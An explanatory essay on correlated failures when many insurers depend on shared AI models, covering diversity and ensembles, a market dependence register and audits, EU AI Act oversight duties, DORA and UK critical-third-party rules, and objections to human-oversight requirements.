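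Stability can produce variety because a replicable method makes the result depend mostly on the seed and only slightly on the data, and the provider can change only the seed.

But the method needs a great deal of data. The amount grows at least roughly with 1/ρ², so when ρ is 1%, it is thousands of times what ordinary training needs, ignoring constants. Dividing the data between three models takes only three times as much as ordinary training. The paper recommends dividing the data unless someone needs replicability for another reason.

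#### What the guarantee leaves out

Some errors remain whatever the training method. Suppose one claim in 1,000 comes from a house with a thatched roof, and such claims follow different rules. A dataset of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case all models trained on it will have equally little information about thatched roofs. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 claims, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. The paper proves that in the worst case every method needs this extra data.

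The main result for repeated training also applies only to people whom a single model judges correctly more than half the time. If each model has an error rate of at most 1% with 99% probability, the result covers at least 96% of people. The rest may include those who most need protection, because if training nearly always produces a model that misjudges someone, retraining with a new seed will probably do the same.

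The paper also assumes that each decision is yes-or-no with one fixed correct answer, and that new cases resemble the training data. The first assumption is a poor fit for an insurance claim on which two good handlers would disagree.

Most companies now adapt an existing foundation model instead of training one from scratch. Suppose one in 20 foundation models always misjudges a particular customer, however the provider adapts it, and the others never do. If three insurers use models built on the same foundation model, the chance that they all refuse her is one in 20. If each insurer's model is built on an independently trained foundation model, the chance falls to one in 8,000.

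#### Random decisions and ensembles

Some cheaper methods prevent the same person from being refused everywhere, and other methods make each decision more accurate. The table compares them for a customer whom one model wrongly refuses 5% of the time.

| Arrangement | A given insurer refuses her | All three refuse her |
|---|---|---|
| **One shared model** | 5% | 5% |
| **One shared model, but each insurer accepts a tenth of refused applicants at random** | 4.5% | 3.6% |
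| **One shared majority vote of three independent models** | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| **A separate independent model at each insurer** | 5% | 0.01% |

Accepting people at random requires no new model, but it helps her only a little. It also means 27% of the people the shared model rightly refuses will get cover from at least one of the three insurers.

The majority vote, a form of ensemble, makes each insurer's decisions much more accurate, but all three insurers refuse any applicant it wrongly rejects. Using a separate model for each insurer best protects applicants from being refused everywhere, but each insurer makes as many errors as before. If there were enough independent data to train nine independent models, each insurer could take a majority vote of its own three, which would provide both benefits.

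### Auditing a whole market

Neither a provider nor an insurer can tell how strongly failures are correlated across a market. Reid and colleagues note that organisations whose agents deal with each other will probably use the same few commercial models, and that they can't tell when this is so unless an agreement requires disclosure. A regulator or industry body could keep a register of what each deployer depends on.

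| What the register records | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| **The model and version behind each product** | A hundred vendors whose products all run on one model |
| **Where the model runs** | Two competing providers in one data centre |
| **Important sources of data** | A list of repair prices that nearly everyone uses |
| **Reserve systems and staff** | Sixty insurers that plan to switch to the same rival or call the same employment agency |
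| **The share of decisions nobody reviews** | Where wrong answers would have the greatest effect |

Concentration among reserve models is easy to overlook. Suppose 70 insurers use model A and 30 use model B. If 60 of the 70 have named B as their reserve, an outage of A would triple B's customers within an hour.

A register shows which components systems share, but systems with no shared components can also make the same errors. To find such errors, the auditor could send the same 2,000 old claims to all hundred insurers' systems. If each system were wrong on 1% of claims and their errors were independent, even ten of them would be extremely unlikely to get the same claim wrong. Suppose the audit finds a dozen claims that at least fifty systems get wrong. These claims may simply be difficult, so the auditor should have experienced handlers decide them without seeing the systems' answers. If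 the handlers find them easy, the shared errors are more worrying, and a different kind of model or a fixed rule might catch them.

If three handlers each decide all 2,000 claims at $20 per decision, establishing the correct answers costs $120,000, or $1,200 per insurer. Running the systems and protecting customers' data would add to this. The results would also go out of date with every new model version, and vendors could train their systems to do well on the test if they obtained the claims.

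Such a register could also help an attacker choose which provider to target, so the regulator would have to restrict access. That would make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

Records of real failures could supplement the tests. Reid and colleagues say such data are scarce because public databases mostly record harm that has already become public. Companies worry about their reputations and rarely report failures they caught in time. An insurer that noticed 20 wrongly lapsed policies and corrected them without reporting the error could have warned the other 99 insurers.

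### The European Union's rules on human oversight

The law mostly treats human oversight and dependence on shared providers separately. Two articles in the EU's AI Act cover oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

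The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

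These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of the Annex III uses, and medical devices and machinery as examples of the products.

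Even then, the hundred insurers may not have these duties, because Annex III covers insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for life and health cover. It probably doesn't cover a system that decides water damage claims.

The articles require the conditions for good oversight but do not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. They also apply to each deployer separately. Each of a hundred insurers could comply by having enough reviewers for its own ordinary workload, but together they would have far too few if the system failed at all of them at once. The duty to suspend a risky system may even add to the demand for people, because a hundred deployers that learn of the same fault will have to stop using the system on the same day. Suspension may well be right if the system is dangerous, but people will then have to decide the claims.

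The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists them as applying since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These rules cover shared providers, but they don't require anyone to work out how many people a provider's customers would need if its model failed.

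### The rules on shared providers

Financial regulators have gone further to address shared dependence, largely because banks and insurers rely on a few cloud companies. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and most insurers to keep a register of their contracts for digital services, consider whether they depend too much on one provider, test their continuity plans and work out how they would leave a provider that supports an important function.

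DORA also lets EU supervisors designate providers as critical and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None was primarily an AI model developer, though some host or develop such models. The supervisors can inspect a critical provider and make recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can require financial firms to suspend their use of it.

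The registers under DORA are the closest existing equivalent to the register of dependence described above. However, they are organised around contracts and services, so they may not show which version of a model decides claims, how many decisions go unreviewed or whether different models make the same errors.

The United Kingdom has had rules for critical third parties to its financial sector since January 2025. The Treasury decides which providers the rules cover, and the Bank of England and two other regulators supervise the resilience of those providers' services. Providers must test how they would cope with severe disruption and practise their response to incidents with some of the firms they serve. This comes close to the joint drill that an insurer can't arrange alone. But in January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not yet having designated any providers.

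The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, can recommend measures but can't enforce them. In October 2025 it published a report on monitoring AI use in finance, focusing on dependence on a few providers. The board found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data.

| | Oversight by one deployer | Shared providers |
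|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** | Sets duties for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | Not covered |
| **AI Act, general-purpose models** | Not covered | Requires providers of the most powerful models to deal with systemic risks |
| **DORA** | Requires continuity and exit plans, but not human review of AI decisions | Gives supervisors direct oversight of critical providers |
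| **UK critical third parties** | Not covered by these rules | Sets resilience duties for designated providers |
| **Financial Stability Board** | No binding rules | Advises authorities on what to monitor |

Article 26 links the two subjects by treating a financial institution's duty to monitor a high-risk system as fulfilled if the institution complies with the governance rules in financial services law. A supervisor could therefore look at AI monitoring together with dependence on providers, but isn't required to. None of these rules requires deployers to plan for enough human backup when a shared AI model fails everywhere.

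A supervisor may not need a new law to consider insurers' exit plans together. If it already sees each plan, it could check whether they all name the same rival provider. It could also ask each insurer how many claims its staff could decide in a day without AI, and compare the total with the number of urgent claims.

### Objections to these measures

One objection is that duplication costs too much. Keeping 25 spare handlers at each of a hundred insurers would mean employing 2,500 people with little to do on most days. If failures were independent, a shared reserve of 125 people, enough for five insurers, would usually be sufficient, since more than five would fail together only about once in five years.

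If all hundred insurers fail together, a shared reserve of 125 people can't decide every claim, but it can decide the urgent ones if they make up only 5% of the total, or 5,000 a day. The cost of human backup therefore depends greatly on how much work can wait. This reserve would have no spare capacity, and it would be enough only if the backlog didn't become urgent. After two weeks without a working system, many of the claims that could wait at first would have become urgent.

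Another objection is that diversity forces some deployers to use a worse system. This is a serious argument against asking half the insurers to use one every day, but a much weaker argument against keeping one in reserve. Suppose the main system gets 1% of claims wrong and the second gets 3% wrong. Sending the second system 20 claims a day for practice adds 0.4 errors a day, which cost $60. Using it for a full day when the main system is down adds 20 errors compared with an ordinary day, which cost $3,000. That is probably better than deciding no claims at all. The choice is harder when the main system is running but giving wrong answers, because a weaker system that often disagrees with it will also raise many false alarms.

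A rule that requires variety can also fail to produce it. If insurers must use at least two vendors, they can buy two products that run on the same model. A rule based on how often systems actually err on the same cases would avoid this, but it would need the kind of market-wide test described above.

Perhaps the most troubling objection to requiring human oversight is that it is often a formality. An insurer can appoint trained reviewers and give them a stop button, and they may still approve everything. This may be worse than having no reviewers, because managers and customers will believe that someone is checking, and the insurer may then rely on the system more.

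Planting errors in the work under review is a partial test of whether reviewers are checking it, since reviewers who approve everything will catch none of them. An insurance supervisor could ask insurers for the results of these tests instead of accepting a list of reviewers' names and training certificates. Insurers would then have a reason to plant errors that are easy to spot, so the supervisor would have to supply at least some of the errors itself.

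Ghanem argues that other kinds of checker can replace human review for the faults they cover. People would then only decide what the system should do, answer for the results and stop it as a last resort. An insurer that followed this advice would spend less on approvals, but it would have fewer handlers who still know how to decide a claim, so it would have to pay separately for them to practise.
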